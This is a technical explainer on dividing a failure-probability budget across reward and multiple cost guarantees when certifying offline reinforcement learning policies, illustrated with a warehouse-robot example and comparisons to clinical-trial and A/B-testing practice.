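# Allocating the failure probability across reward and multiple cost guarantees

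## What the error budget δ has to cover

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from records of past decisions, without trying anything in the live system. It produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Hospitals, online services and operators of robots keep large stores of such records, and many of them cannot risk a trial run of a poor policy. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a method for computing a lower confidence bound on a new policy's average result from old data alone. With a chosen confidence, the true average is no lower than this bound.

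Most applications involve several outcomes. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) studied text-message notifications, where a company wants to retain more users (a "goal" outcome) without a large rise in messaging costs (a "guardrail" outcome). Anyone who deploys a policy on such evidence makes several claims, and each of them can be wrong. The error budget δ is the largest probability of a wrong certification that the user accepts, often 5% or 10%. Before dividing δ among the claims, the user has to decide which event's probability it limits, and published methods differ on this.

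### From logged data to a confidence bound

The data consist of n trajectories. Each trajectory records every state, action, reward and cost in one episode, such as one trip of a warehouse robot or one day of insulin doses. In the simplest case, all the trajectories come from the baseline policy π₀, which is in use now and stays in use if the new policy fails the check.

The user first splits the trajectories into a training set, used to search for one promising policy π (the candidate), and a test set, used only to check it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) puts a fifth of the trajectories in the training set and the rest in the test set, and justifies the split with a small calculation. Suppose the search tests two policies on all the data. Each test can pass a bad policy with probability δ, so the chance that at least one bad policy passes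 can reach 2δ, and a real search covers far more than two. If the user chooses a single candidate before touching the test data, only that policy can pass by luck.

The check itself is a case of off-policy evaluation: estimating a policy's reward and costs from data that another policy collected. The usual tool is importance sampling. Suppose that at some junction the baseline robot turns left with probability 0.5, while the candidate would turn left with probability 0.8. Left turns at that junction are then too rare in the data by a factor of 1.6, and each one should count 1.6 times. The importance weight of a whole trajectory τ is the product of such ratios over its T steps,

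w(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ), for t = 1, …, T,

where aₜ is the action in state sₜ. The estimate of the candidate's average return on quantity i is the weighted mean over the n test trajectories,

Ĵᵢ(π) = (1/n) Σⱼ w(τⱼ) Rᵢ(τⱼ),

where Rᵢ(τ) is the total of quantity i (parcels, collisions, energy) along the trajectory. One weight per trajectory serves the reward and every cost.

The method needs no model of the warehouse. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The response probabilities are the same under either policy, so they cancel in the ratio. The estimate is unbiased as long as π₀ gives some probability to every action the candidate may choose. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that importance sampling can't be used without knowing π₀'s action probabilities.

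But the estimate is noisy because each weight is a product of per-step ratios. Ten steps with a ratio of 1.6 give a weight of about 110, and ten steps with a ratio of 0.5 give about 0.001, so a handful of trajectories can determine nearly the whole estimate. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a common remedy, which is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This introduces some bias but can greatly reduce the variance.

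Because the estimate is noisy, the user should accept a claim only when the data support it with something to spare. Let Δᵢ be the true margin by which the candidate meets claim i. For the reward this is the candidate's return minus the baseline's; for a cost it is the limit minus the candidate's cost, where the limit may be a fixed number or the baseline's own cost. Let Δ̂ᵢ be the estimate of that margin from the test data and sᵢ its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the per-trajectory values divided by √n. The one-sided lower confidence bound is the estimate minus a critical value times the standard error:

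Lᵢ = Δ̂ᵢ − z · sᵢ.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) uses a bound of this form and keeps the current policy if no candidate's bound exceeds the current policy's value. The critical value z determines how often the bound is too high. For a 5% error rate on one claim, z is 1.645, which a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. With few trajectories, Student's t distribution gives a somewhat larger value. Claim i passes if Lᵢ is above zero, or equivalently if the standardised margin Δ̂ᵢ / sᵢ exceeds z.

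The 5% is approximate because it assumes the estimate is close to normally distributed. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues tested this assumption on a gamma distribution whose long upper tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns. Over 100,000 trials, the t bound erred less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the sample grew towards 2,000.

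That is less reassuring for a cost than for a reward, because the user wants to know that a cost is not too high. With a long tail, the estimated cost and its standard error are both likely to be too small until a rare, heavily weighted collision appears in the test data. There is a partial workaround for fixed limits on how often something bad happens. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) score a trajectory 1 if it is free of the undesirable outcome and 0 otherwise, which turns the cost back into a quantity to bound from below.

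### Two kinds of mistake

With one reward and m costs, there are k = m + 1 claims: the reward improves on the baseline, and each cost stays within its limit. The user approves the candidate only if all k claims pass. The user can therefore err by approving a bad policy, meaning one that breaks at least one claim, or by refusing a good policy that meets every claim.

The error budget limits only the first mistake, approving a bad policy. A refusal leaves the baseline in place, so a procedure that refuses everything satisfies any δ, however small. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets their definition of safety. A useful comparison of methods therefore also needs the pass rate, which is the probability that the user approves a policy that truly meets every claim. Statisticians call this power. On a given data set,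 raising z makes approvals of both bad and good policies rarer.

The loss of power can be severe. One of the 2017 paper's examples is a regression problem with δ = 0.05. With Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known range, the procedure needed about 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time. With the approximate bound from Student's t, it needed about 1,500. Much applied work accepts the approximate bound for this reason.

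A simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes shows both mistakes. It appears in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), the version of the framework published in *Science*. The safety requirement was that a new dosing policy not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar in its objective often proposed policies that made it more common. The algorithm with a safety test never did so in 200 trials, but it needed between one and five months of data to improve on the initial treatment.

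### Three promises that δ can stand for

The most direct reading of δ concerns the decision to deploy. Write π̂ for the candidate, with a hat because it depends on the data. The approval guarantee is

Pr(the user approves π̂, and Δᵢ(π̂) < 0 for at least one i) ≤ δ.

Under Cho and colleagues' definition of safety, the probability that the returned policy falls below an agreed fraction of the baseline's value on at least one guardrail must not exceed the budget. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) treats costs as negative rewards and likewise requires the policy to do well enough on all objectives together. Its requirement is Bayesian, conditional on the data in hand, so the uncertainty is about the environment. In the formula above, a given policy either breaks a claim or does not, and the uncertainty comes from which trajectories the user happens to have. The paper's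 experiments still measure something close to the approval guarantee, the share of runs in which the returned policy does worse than the baseline on at least one objective.

A user may want more than a yes or no. Simultaneous bounds are k lower bounds that are all correct at once with high probability:

Pr(Δᵢ(π̂) ≥ Lᵢ for every i) ≥ 1 − δ.

With these bounds, the user can publish every figure, such as "at least two more parcels an hour, and collisions at least 10% under the limit", and state with confidence 1 − δ that all of them hold together. The bounds also imply the approval guarantee. If the user approves a policy that breaks claim i, then Δᵢ is negative while Lᵢ is positive, so at least one bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ. The approval guarantee does not imply valid bounds, because a procedure can make good decisions without producing trustworthy figures.

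The per-claim guarantee comes from the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and their co-authors named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. An algorithm a takes data D and returns a policy a(D). For each claim the user supplies a function gᵢ that is positive when the policy misbehaves, which in the notation used here means gᵢ = −Δᵢ, and a separate error limit δᵢ. The algorithm is Seldonian if

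Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i = 1, …, k.

A refusal has to count as keeping every claim. (The 2017 paper prints the opposite sign, evidently by mistake, since the same passage treats constant refusal as safe.) The words "for each i" are outside the probability, so, as Thomas and colleagues point out, each constraint has its own guarantee and nothing follows directly about all of them together. This suits a user who cares more about some claims than others and would accept, for instance, a 1% risk on collisions with people and a 10% risk on battery use. A user who wants a joint guarantee can still get one in this framework by defining a single g that equals 0 if all the conditions hold and 1 otherwise, which recovers the approval guarantee.

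Two claims are enough to separate the promises. Take a reward and one cost, and consider what can happen on a single data set:

| What happens | Approval guarantee | Simultaneous bounds | Per-claim guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves a good policy, but the reward bound is too high | no error | error | no error |
| The user refuses a policy that breaks the cost limit, and the reward bound is too high | no error | error | no error |
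| The user approves a policy that loses reward but keeps the cost limit | error | error | error on the reward claim only |
| The user approves a policy that fails on both | one error | one error | one error on each claim |

In the first row, the data may give a lower bound of four parcels an hour on the gain when the true gain is three. The policy is still an improvement, so the decision is right, but the published bound is false. The chance of at least one such error grows with the number of bounds. If two 95% bounds err independently, both are correct with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, which is too low for a 95% guarantee that both hold at once.

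The last two rows distinguish the per-claim guarantee from the approval guarantee. Suppose there are 100 equally likely data sets and an algorithm has δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.05. On five of the data sets it returns a policy that loses reward, and on five others it returns one that breaks the cost limit. Each claim holds on 95 data sets, so the per-claim guarantee holds, but the user deploys a bad policy on ten of the 100. If both faults occurred on the same five data sets, the user would deploy a bad policy on only five. Both cases satisfy the per-claim guarantee, which alone implies only that the overall risk is at most the sum of the δᵢ, by the union bound. Whether a particular approval test can err that often depends on how the test works and how the user chose the candidate.

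When the only decision is whether to deploy, the approval guarantee covers the relevant harm. Simultaneous bounds are more demanding, but they are worth using when other people will rely on the individual figures or when the user may change a limit after seeing the results.

### A warehouse robot with five claims

One example will serve for comparing the methods. A warehouse operator has logged trips from its robots' present policy and has trained a candidate that should move more parcels per hour. It must also stay within limits on four costs: near-collisions with people, damaged parcels, energy use and time spent blocking aisles. That makes m = 4 and k = 5, and the operator sets δ = 0.05. The test data give these standardised margins:

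| Claim | Standardised margin |
|---|---|
| Reward: parcels per hour improve on the baseline | 1.9 |
| Cost 1: near-collisions within limit | 2.6 |
| Cost 2: damaged parcels within limit | 2.8 |
| Cost 3: energy use within limit | 3.0 |
| Cost 4: blocked aisles within limit | 3.0 |

The reward is the hardest of the five claims to establish. Suppose the estimated gain is 3.8 parcels an hour with a standard error of 2.0, which gives the margin of 1.9 standard errors. If the reward were the only claim, the critical value would be 1.645, the lower bound would be 3.8 − 1.645 × 2.0 = 0.51 parcels an hour, and the candidate would pass. Each of the four costs would also pass if tested alone. But with a common critical value above 1.9, the reward claim would fail and the robots would stay on their old policy, whatever the cost estimates are. What should the critical value be when five claims share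 a single budget of 5%?

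## Dividing δ among the claims with a union bound

The oldest approach divides the 5% into five parts and tests each claim at its own, smaller error rate. If the operator gives each claim 1%, the critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.326, and the reward claim, with its margin of 1.9, fails. But the stricter test gives the operator the approval guarantee, simultaneous bounds and a per-claim guarantee together, without requiring knowledge of how the five estimates depend on one another.

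### Why the error rates add up

Let Eᵢ be the event that bound i is wrong, meaning that Lᵢ is above the true margin Δᵢ. Let N be the number of wrong bounds among the k. The average of N is the sum of the separate error probabilities, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent. Whenever at least one bound is wrong, N is 1 or more, so the probability of at least one error can't exceed the average of N:

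Pr(E₁ or E₂ or … or Eₖ) ≤ E[N] = Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) + … + Pr(Eₖ).

If the user picks shares δ₁, …, δₖ that add up to δ and computes the i-th bound so that it errs with probability at most δᵢ, then by the union bound all k bounds are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Equal shares of δ/k are the Bonferroni split, named after Carlo Bonferroni. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (2025) cites George Boole's *Laws of Thought* (1854) and a 1936 paper by Bonferroni for the union bound.

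The proof doesn't require the estimates to be independent, and the warehouse estimates are not. The same importance weight multiplies the parcels, the near-collisions and the energy use of a trip, so one heavily weighted trip can shift all five estimates together. The operator doesn't need to model this dependence. The argument also holds at any sample size for which the separate bounds hold. The operator can use Hoeffding's inequality for one cost and a t bound for another, or take the energy figures from a different set of logs.

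The bounds hold simultaneously, so a manager who later tightens the energy limit can check the candidate against the published energy bound without using any more of δ.

The union bound wastes a noticeable part of the risk budget only when the errors tend to occur together. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) works through the possible cases for a planning problem, and the same arithmetic applies here. If no two errors can happen together, the joint risk is exactly the sum of the individual risks. If all the errors always happen together, the joint risk is only δ/k, which in the warehouse is 1% instead of 5%. If the errors are independent, the joint risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, so an operator who knew that the five estimates were independent could lower the critical value only from 2.326 to 2.319.

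### One test per objective in MO-HCPI

Satija and colleagues apply the equal split to policies learned from logs. Their algorithm, Multi-Objective High-Confidence Policy Improvement (MO-HCPI), extends the single-reward test of Thomas and colleagues to d objectives, where d = k.

Each objective gets its own test because a single test on a weighted sum would let a large gain on one objective hide a loss on another. For example, a robot that moved many more parcels could pass such a test even if it also hit more people.

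1. The user splits the trajectories into a training set and a test set, and chooses δ and a weight λᵢ for each objective.
2. An ordinary offline learning method searches the training set for a policy π with a high weighted sum of returns, Σ λᵢ Jᵢ(π), where Jᵢ(π) is the policy's true average return on objective i.
3. On the test set, the algorithm computes an importance-sampling estimate Ĵᵢ(π) for each objective.
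4. From each estimate it subtracts a width cᵢ, computed at level δ/d, so that Pr(Jᵢ(π) ≥ Ĵᵢ(π) − cᵢ) ≥ 1 − δ/d.
5. It compares each lower bound with μᵢ, the baseline's average return on that objective in the data. If all d bounds reach their thresholds, it returns π. Otherwise the baseline stays.

The weights λᵢ guide the search for a policy, but they do not affect the error shares. A user who cares ten times as much about collisions as about energy still gets the same share, δ/d, for both.

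The proof uses the same step that leads from simultaneous bounds to the approval guarantee. If the algorithm returns a policy π with Jᵢ(π) < μᵢ, its lower bound for objective i was at least μᵢ and was therefore wrong. By step 4, this happens with probability at most δ/d. By the union bound over the d objectives, the probability of returning a policy with Jᵢ(π) < μᵢ for at least one i is at most δ.

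The proof leaves two gaps. First, the threshold μᵢ is the baseline's average in the logs, not its true return. If the baseline happened to do worse than usual during logging, μᵢ is too low, and a policy slightly worse than the baseline can pass even if every bound holds. Bounding the difference between candidate and baseline directly, as in the warehouse example, avoids this problem, and a fixed cost limit doesn't have it. Second, the proof covers one policy chosen without the test data, but the experiments tried ten mixtures of the learned policy and the baseline on the same test set.

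#### Student's t or empirical Bernstein

The width cᵢ depends on the choice of inequality, and Satija and colleagues tried two. One was an extension of the empirical Bernstein inequality, which needs no normal distribution. It applies to non-negative values and first cuts every importance-weighted return down to a ceiling c, so that no single trajectory can dominate. With n trajectories and δ′ = δ/d, the lower bound is

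Ȳ − √(2v ln(2/δ′) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ′) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ is the mean of the truncated returns and v their sample variance. Truncation can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true one. The other choice was the Student's t bound, at level δ/d.

They reported that the Bernstein version, with c = 0.5, gave very conservative solutions, and they used the t-test in all their experiments. In the warehouse example, the square-root term alone would make all five claims fail, even if truncation had left the estimates unchanged. That term equals √(2 ln(2/δ′)) standard errors, which is 3.26 at δ′ = 0.01, and the largest margin is 3.0.

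The t-test is less rigorous. Satija and colleagues concede that its assumption of normally distributed returns is "technically false", but rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages over many trajectories are approximately normal. They accept that the failure rate could exceed δ in theory but think this unlikely in practice, and it stayed below δ in their grid-world experiments.

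Splitting δ makes this approximation worse, because small shares depend on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal curve fits least well. With 2,500 test trajectories and weighted costs that have a long upper tail (a skewness of 5), the leading correction for skewness implies that a cost bound with a nominal error rate of 5% errs about 6.1% of the time, roughly 20% too often. At a nominal rate of 1%, it errs about 1.5% of the time, or about 50% too often. In the warehouse, the error rates of the four cost bounds alone would add up to about 6%, more than the whole budget. With t bounds, the union bound still requires no assumption about dependence between the claims, but the guarantee no longer holds at every sample size.

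### Unequal shares

The proof of the union bound requires only that the shares add up to δ. The warehouse operator could give 3% to the reward and 0.5% to each of the four costs:

| Claim | Standardised margin | Critical value, equal shares of 0.01 | Critical value, unequal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.9 | 2.326 (fails) | 1.881 at 0.03 (passes) |
| Near-collisions | 2.6 | 2.326 (passes) | 2.576 at 0.005 (passes) |
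| Damaged parcels | 2.8 | 2.326 (passes) | 2.576 at 0.005 (passes) |
| Energy use | 3.0 | 2.326 (passes) | 2.576 at 0.005 (passes) |
| Blocked aisles | 3.0 | 2.326 (passes) | 2.576 at 0.005 (passes) |

All five claims now pass, and the new policy goes into service. The lower bound on the reward gain rises from −0.85 to +0.04 parcels an hour. That is enough for approval, but it is very small as a published guarantee.

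Statisticians know this as the weighted Bonferroni method. They usually describe it in terms of p-values, where a claim's p-value is the smallest error rate at which it would pass. *Frasian Inference* (2012) describes dividing each p-value by a weight and then applying the ordinary Bonferroni test. The error guarantee holds for any non-negative weights with a fixed total, so the user can base the weights on prior beliefs without weakening the guarantee.

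#### When to fix the shares

The unequal shares in the table fit the margins suspiciously well, with 1.9 barely above 1.881 and 2.6 barely above 2.576, so it matters whether the operator chose them before seeing the test data. The p-values of the five claims are 2.9%, 0.47%, 0.26%, 0.13% and 0.13%, which add up to 3.9%. Whenever this sum is below δ, some division of δ makes every claim pass, and an operator who has seen the test data can find it.

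Choosing the shares after seeing the results breaks the simultaneous bounds. The proof requires bound i to err with probability at most δᵢ, which holds only if δᵢ is a fixed number. Suppose all five true margins are exactly zero and the estimates are independent. With fixed shares, the chance that any lower bound is above zero is at most 5%. If the operator instead looks at the results first and gives the entire 5% to the claim with the largest estimated standardised margin, a false bound appears whenever any of the five estimated standardised margins exceeds 1.645. This has probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

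The user therefore has to choose the shares from prior knowledge or from the training set. *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule* (2025) does something similar with two experiments, using the test statistics of the first to choose the weights for the second. *Improving power in genome-wide association studies*, however, considers estimating the signals on one part of a data set and running a weighted test on the other. This beats an unweighted test on the second part, but not an unweighted test on all the data.

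The objection is weaker for policies learned from logs. The search for the candidate has already used the training set, so estimating the margins from it requires no additional data. Those estimates tend to be too optimistic, because the search picked the policy that looked best on the same trajectories. The bias is probably largest for the reward, which the search was designed to increase, so an operator who uses the training estimates without correcting them may give the reward too small a share of δ.

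#### What the shares should maximise

The best-known formulas for optimal weights come from fields where each individual discovery has value. *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule* maximises the probability that at least one test succeeds. The genetics work maximises the average power over all tests, and its best weights rise and then fall as the signal gets stronger. Very weak signals get little weight because their tests would fail anyway.

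That is poor advice for deployment, where a single failed claim keeps the old policy in place and the operator's natural target is the pass rate. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (2010) has a result that fits more closely. It derives weights that maximise the lowest power of any test, provided that a given fraction of the tests have high power.

Unequal shares can help when some claims have larger margins than others. Suppose the estimates are independent and the true margins are 2.5 standard errors for the reward and 4.5 for each cost. All five claims then pass 54% of the time under equal shares, and 66% of the time when the reward gets 3% and each cost gets 0.5%. Halving each cost's share only slightly lowers its chance of passing because its margin is large.

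But if the true margins were those in the table, from 1.9 to 3.0, the same unequal shares would lower the pass rate from 7.8% to 6.7%, because the cost claims depend on their shares almost as much as the reward claim does. The candidate's passing with unequal shares on this one data set is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on the next. Unequal shares are worth using when the training data show that some claims can be met by a wide margin.

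### Risk allocation in control engineering

Control engineers have studied the same division for longer, under the name risk allocation. They work with a chance constraint, which caps the probability that a machine violates any of several physical limits, such as the walls of a track. Ono and colleagues explain the idea with a racing car that must reach the goal quickly with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. One driver could keep the same distance from the wall everywhere. A better driver goes close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and stays well away on the straights, where driving close gains nothing. Both drivers take the same total risk, but the second is faster because more of that risk is taken where it saves the most time.

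The arithmetic is almost the same as in certification. For normally distributed disturbances, the required distance from a wall is the standard deviation of the car's position times a critical value set by that wall's share of the risk. In *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review of chance-constrained optimisation, Geng and Xie (2019) note that optimising the shares as well makes the problem intractable in general, and that most people use equal shares.

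*Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) still gives equal risk to the upper and lower volume limits of its reservoirs, and *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) also divides its allowance equally when it uses the Bonferroni approximation. Hou and Roald (2020), in *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow*, warn that equal shares are too cautious when only a few constraints come close to being broken, or when some are perfectly correlated. In their power grid model, all generators respond to the same total imbalance, so their outputs rise and fall together. Instead of dividing the risk, Hou and Roald use 10,000 simulated disturbances to tune a single safety parameter until the joint violation rate meets the target.

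Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, recompute the shares while the vehicle is moving. They point out that fixed shares assign the same risk to a hazard whether it is near or far. Their controller plans ten steps ahead with a total risk of at most 15%, and at every sampling instant it chooses the shares together with the control inputs and one of 125 feedback laws. Convex approximations keep this fast. The quickest version took 0.35 seconds per decision on average with an obstacle in the way, compared with 224 seconds for an exhaustive search over the feedback laws.

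An operator certifying a policy can't copy the online part. In the control problem, the risk is that the vehicle will leave its allowed region, and the engineers assume they know the distribution of the disturbances. They can revise the shares at each step because the disturbances haven't happened yet. In certification, δᵢ is the probability that the logged data are misleading about claim i. Once the operator has looked at the test data, that error has either happened or not, and moving the shares then leads to the 23% error rate calculated above. The operator can still run the optimisation on the training set.

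Ono and colleagues' argument that the union bound is usually nearly exact in practical problems doesn't carry over so easily to the five warehouse estimates either. Their reason is that a vehicle that hits one obstacle rarely hits another at the same moment. Errors in the warehouse estimates are much more likely to coincide, because they come from the same trips with the same weights.

### Difficulty against severity

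The racing car example suggests dividing δ by difficulty, with more for the claims that are hardest to establish. A second principle is to divide it by severity, with less for the claims whose failure would do the most harm. Ono and colleagues use this principle too, in their example of a small passenger aircraft. The probability of missing a scheduled goal must stay below 1%, but the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must stay below 0.0001%.

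Sharing δ by difficulty and sharing it by severity agree when the harder claims are also less harmful to get wrong. In the warehouse, they agree on the reward, which has the smallest margin and would lose the operator some parcels if wrongly certified. They disagree on near-collisions with people, which have the next smallest margin. Sharing by difficulty would give that claim the second-largest part of δ, while sharing by severity would give it the smallest.

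A claim's importance can justify either a larger or a smaller share of δ. *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule* mentions that weights chosen in advance could reflect the relative importance of the hypotheses. A scientist looking for discoveries should give an important hypothesis a larger share, because missing it would be a loss, but someone certifying that a robot is safe should give an important claim a smaller share, because wrongly accepting it would be a disaster.

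Severity is the better principle to apply first, because it concerns how much risk the user will accept, while difficulty only affects how often good policies pass. The operator can cap the share of δ given to each claim whose failure would be severe, then divide the rest according to difficulty. With a cap of 0.5% on the near-collision claim, the unequal shares in the table are still allowed, and the candidate passes. A cap of 0.1% requires a margin of 3.09. The candidate's margin is 2.6, so it fails however the operator divides the other 4.9%.

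Strict ceilings increase the required margin only moderately, because the normal distribution has thin tails. Going from 1% to 0.1% adds about 0.76 standard errors, and the aircraft's step from 1% to 0.0001% about doubles the margin, from 2.33 to 4.75. (With skewed costs, t bounds are unreliable at error rates this small.) If the estimated margin and the spread of the data stayed the same, the warehouse operator would need about 41% more test trajectories to move the near-collision claim from 2.6 to 3.09 standard errors.

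## Testing every claim at the full δ when all must pass

An operator that only has to decide whether to deploy does not need to divide δ. It can test each of the five claims at the full 5%, where the critical value is 1.645, and approve the candidate if all five pass. The probability of approving a bad policy is still at most 5%.

### Why a wrong approval requires one particular error

Suppose the operator chose the candidate before looking at the test data, and the candidate breaks claim j, for instance the limit on damaged parcels. The operator approves it only if all five tests pass, including the one for damaged parcels. That test wrongly passes with probability at most δ. The other four tests can block the candidate, but they can't make its approval more likely, so

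Pr(all k tests pass) ≤ Pr(test j passes) ≤ δ.

The operator doesn't need to know which claim is false, because the bound is the same for every j. If the candidate breaks several claims, several tests must err together for it to pass. The argument allows any dependence between the estimates, so sharing importance weights doesn't invalidate it. Simultaneous bounds need δ to be split because they fail if any one bound is wrong.

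The bound holds for each training set, so it also holds on average over the candidates the search might return. In the earlier example, an algorithm met both per-claim limits of 5% and still deployed a bad policy on ten data sets out of 100. With full-δ tests, that could therefore happen only if the choice of candidate depended on the test data.

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The hypothesis that the operator tries to reject, "at least one claim is false", is a union of k simpler hypotheses, and the operator rejects it only if the data reject all k of them. A union–intersection test rejects if any one of its component tests rejects. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) includes a correction for readers who had swapped the two names. The distinction matters because running each component test at level α gives a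 union–intersection test an overall error rate above α.

### One p-value for the whole candidate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, give the same argument in terms of p-values. Their method adjusts a trained prediction model by choosing a setting λ, such as the score above which an object detector reports an object. The user places a limit αₗ on each of m risks, and a setting is acceptable only if it respects all m limits. For setting λⱼ, let pⱼ,ₗ be the p-value for the hypothesis that risk l is over its limit. Their Proposition 6 concerns the largest of these,

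pⱼ = max(pⱼ,₁, …, pⱼ,ₘ).

If at least one risk is over its limit, then Pr(pⱼ ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1, so pⱼ is a valid p-value for the setting as a whole. This follows because pⱼ is the largest of the setting's p-values. If risk l is over its limit, pⱼ can be at most u only when pⱼ,ₗ is at most u, which has probability at most u.

The combined p-value is valid as long as each component p-value is valid by itself. For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use p-values that are valid at every sample size, so the combined p-value is too. The t tests are approximate, and the combined guarantee is only as good as the worst approximation, so with the skewed costs considered earlier, the chance of approving a bad policy could reach about 6.1%.

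Their main demonstration is an object detector for photographs, with separate limits on missed objects, badly drawn outlines and wrong labels. The procedure applies the full δ = 0.1 to each risk instead of dividing it among the three, although it does correct for the number of settings it tries. In another experiment, an image classifier had to limit both its false alarms about unfamiliar images and the errors in its predictions for familiar ones. One version of the procedure broke the limits in 10% of trials at δ = 0.1, so it used the full allowed failure probability.

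In the warehouse, the largest of the five p-values is 2.9%, for the reward. It is below 5%, so the operator approves the candidate. Equivalently, the margins range from 1.9 to 3.0, and all exceed 1.645.

### Why any split is worse for approval alone

The shares in a split are nonnegative and add up to δ, so no share is larger than δ. A candidate that passes every test under a split therefore also passes every test at the full δ. The full-δ rule usually approves more candidates as well. In the earlier example, with true margins of 2.5 standard errors for the reward and 4.5 for each cost, a good policy passes 80% of the time under the full-δ rule, compared with 54% under equal shares and 66% under the unequal ones.

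An operator who asks for a 5% approval guarantee and divides it equally among five claims gets a 1% guarantee, because a bad candidate still has to pass a test at the 1% level. The equal split in MO-HCPI is stricter than necessary for the same reason. An operator who wants a 1% guarantee can set δ to 1% directly.

The argument also explains why the approval remained valid when the operator chose the shares after seeing the test results. That choice invalidated the simultaneous bounds, but the p-values added up to 5% or less, so each was at most 5%.

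Because δ isn't divided among the claims, the operator has no reason to give difficult claims a larger share. It can still account for severity by setting a separate limit δᵢ for each claim. No limit can exceed δ, but the limits don't have to add up to a particular total. Suppose the operator tests near-collisions at 0.5% and everything else at 5%. The near-collision margin of 2.6 exceeds the critical value of 2.576, and the candidate passes. A policy that breaks the near-collision limit now has at most a 0.5% chance of approval, and any other bad policy has at most a 5% chance. The operator gets both the Seldonian per-claim guarantee and the approval guarantee.

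The critical value can't go below 1.645, even though the rule looks conservative in some cases. If all five true margins were zero and the estimates were independent, the chance of approval would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. But if the candidate falls just short on one claim and easily meets the other four, the chance is almost exactly 5%. The operator has to plan for the second case because it can't tell beforehand which kind of candidate it has.

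### Drug trials in which every endpoint must succeed

Drug regulators have used this rule for years. When a drug must succeed on every one of several outcomes measured in a trial, those outcomes are called co-primary endpoints. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to drug companies, gives the example of acute treatments for migraine. A company may have to show that more patients are free of headache two hours after a dose, and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, which may be nausea or sensitivity to light or sound. Each endpoint keeps the usual significance level, because there is "only one path" to a successful trial.

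The guidance contrasts this with a burn treatment that might speed up healing or reduce scarring, where either effect would be worth having. There the company has two chances of a false success. If the two endpoints are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the drug's favour, the chance of at least one false positive is about 5%. With ten such endpoints it is about 22%, so the company has to correct for the number of endpoints.

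Requiring success on every endpoint makes trials larger. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* reports that a trial needing 64 participants per group for one endpoint needs 78 if either of two endpoints will do, and 83 if both must succeed. To compensate, some people have proposed testing each co-primary endpoint at 6% or 7% instead of 5%. The FDA rejects this, arguing that a looser test would make it harder to interpret the effect on each aspect of the disease. It would also raise the risk of a false success. A drug that plainly relieves headache but does nothing for nausea would almost always pass the headache test, so testing nausea at 7% would let the drug pass both tests about 7% of the time.

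The FDA also accepts a single combined endpoint for migraine, which needs only one test and counts a patient as a success only if both the pain and the other symptom are gone. A warehouse operator could similarly count the trips that have no near-collision, no damage and no blocked aisle, but would then be certifying a different claim. As with a weighted sum of objectives, fewer damaged parcels could hide more near-collisions, and the FDA gives a similar warning about composite endpoints in its guidance.

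### Spotify's rule for releasing product changes

Online companies face a mixture of both cases. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify decides whether to release a change after an A/B test, which gives the change to one random group of users and not to another. The company hopes to raise its success metrics and wants to be sure that its guardrail metrics don't fall by more than a set tolerance. In one example, the change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are the guardrail, so that the extra music doesn't come at the expense of podcasts.

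The core of Spotify's rule is to release a change if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail is significantly within its tolerance. With S success metrics and an overall error rate of α, Spotify tests each guardrail at the full α and each success metric at α/S.

The success metrics need a correction because only one of them has to improve, whereas every guardrail has to pass. The claim "at least one success metric improves" is false only if none of the S metrics improves. In that case each of the S tests is another chance to declare an improvement by mistake, and by the union bound the total chance is at most S × α/S = α. The group therefore counts as one test at level α. That test and the guardrail tests must all pass, so they need no further correction. With five success metrics, five guardrails and α = 5%, Spotify tests each success metric at 1% and each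 guardrail at 5%. Dividing α equally among all ten metrics would mean testing each at 0.5%.

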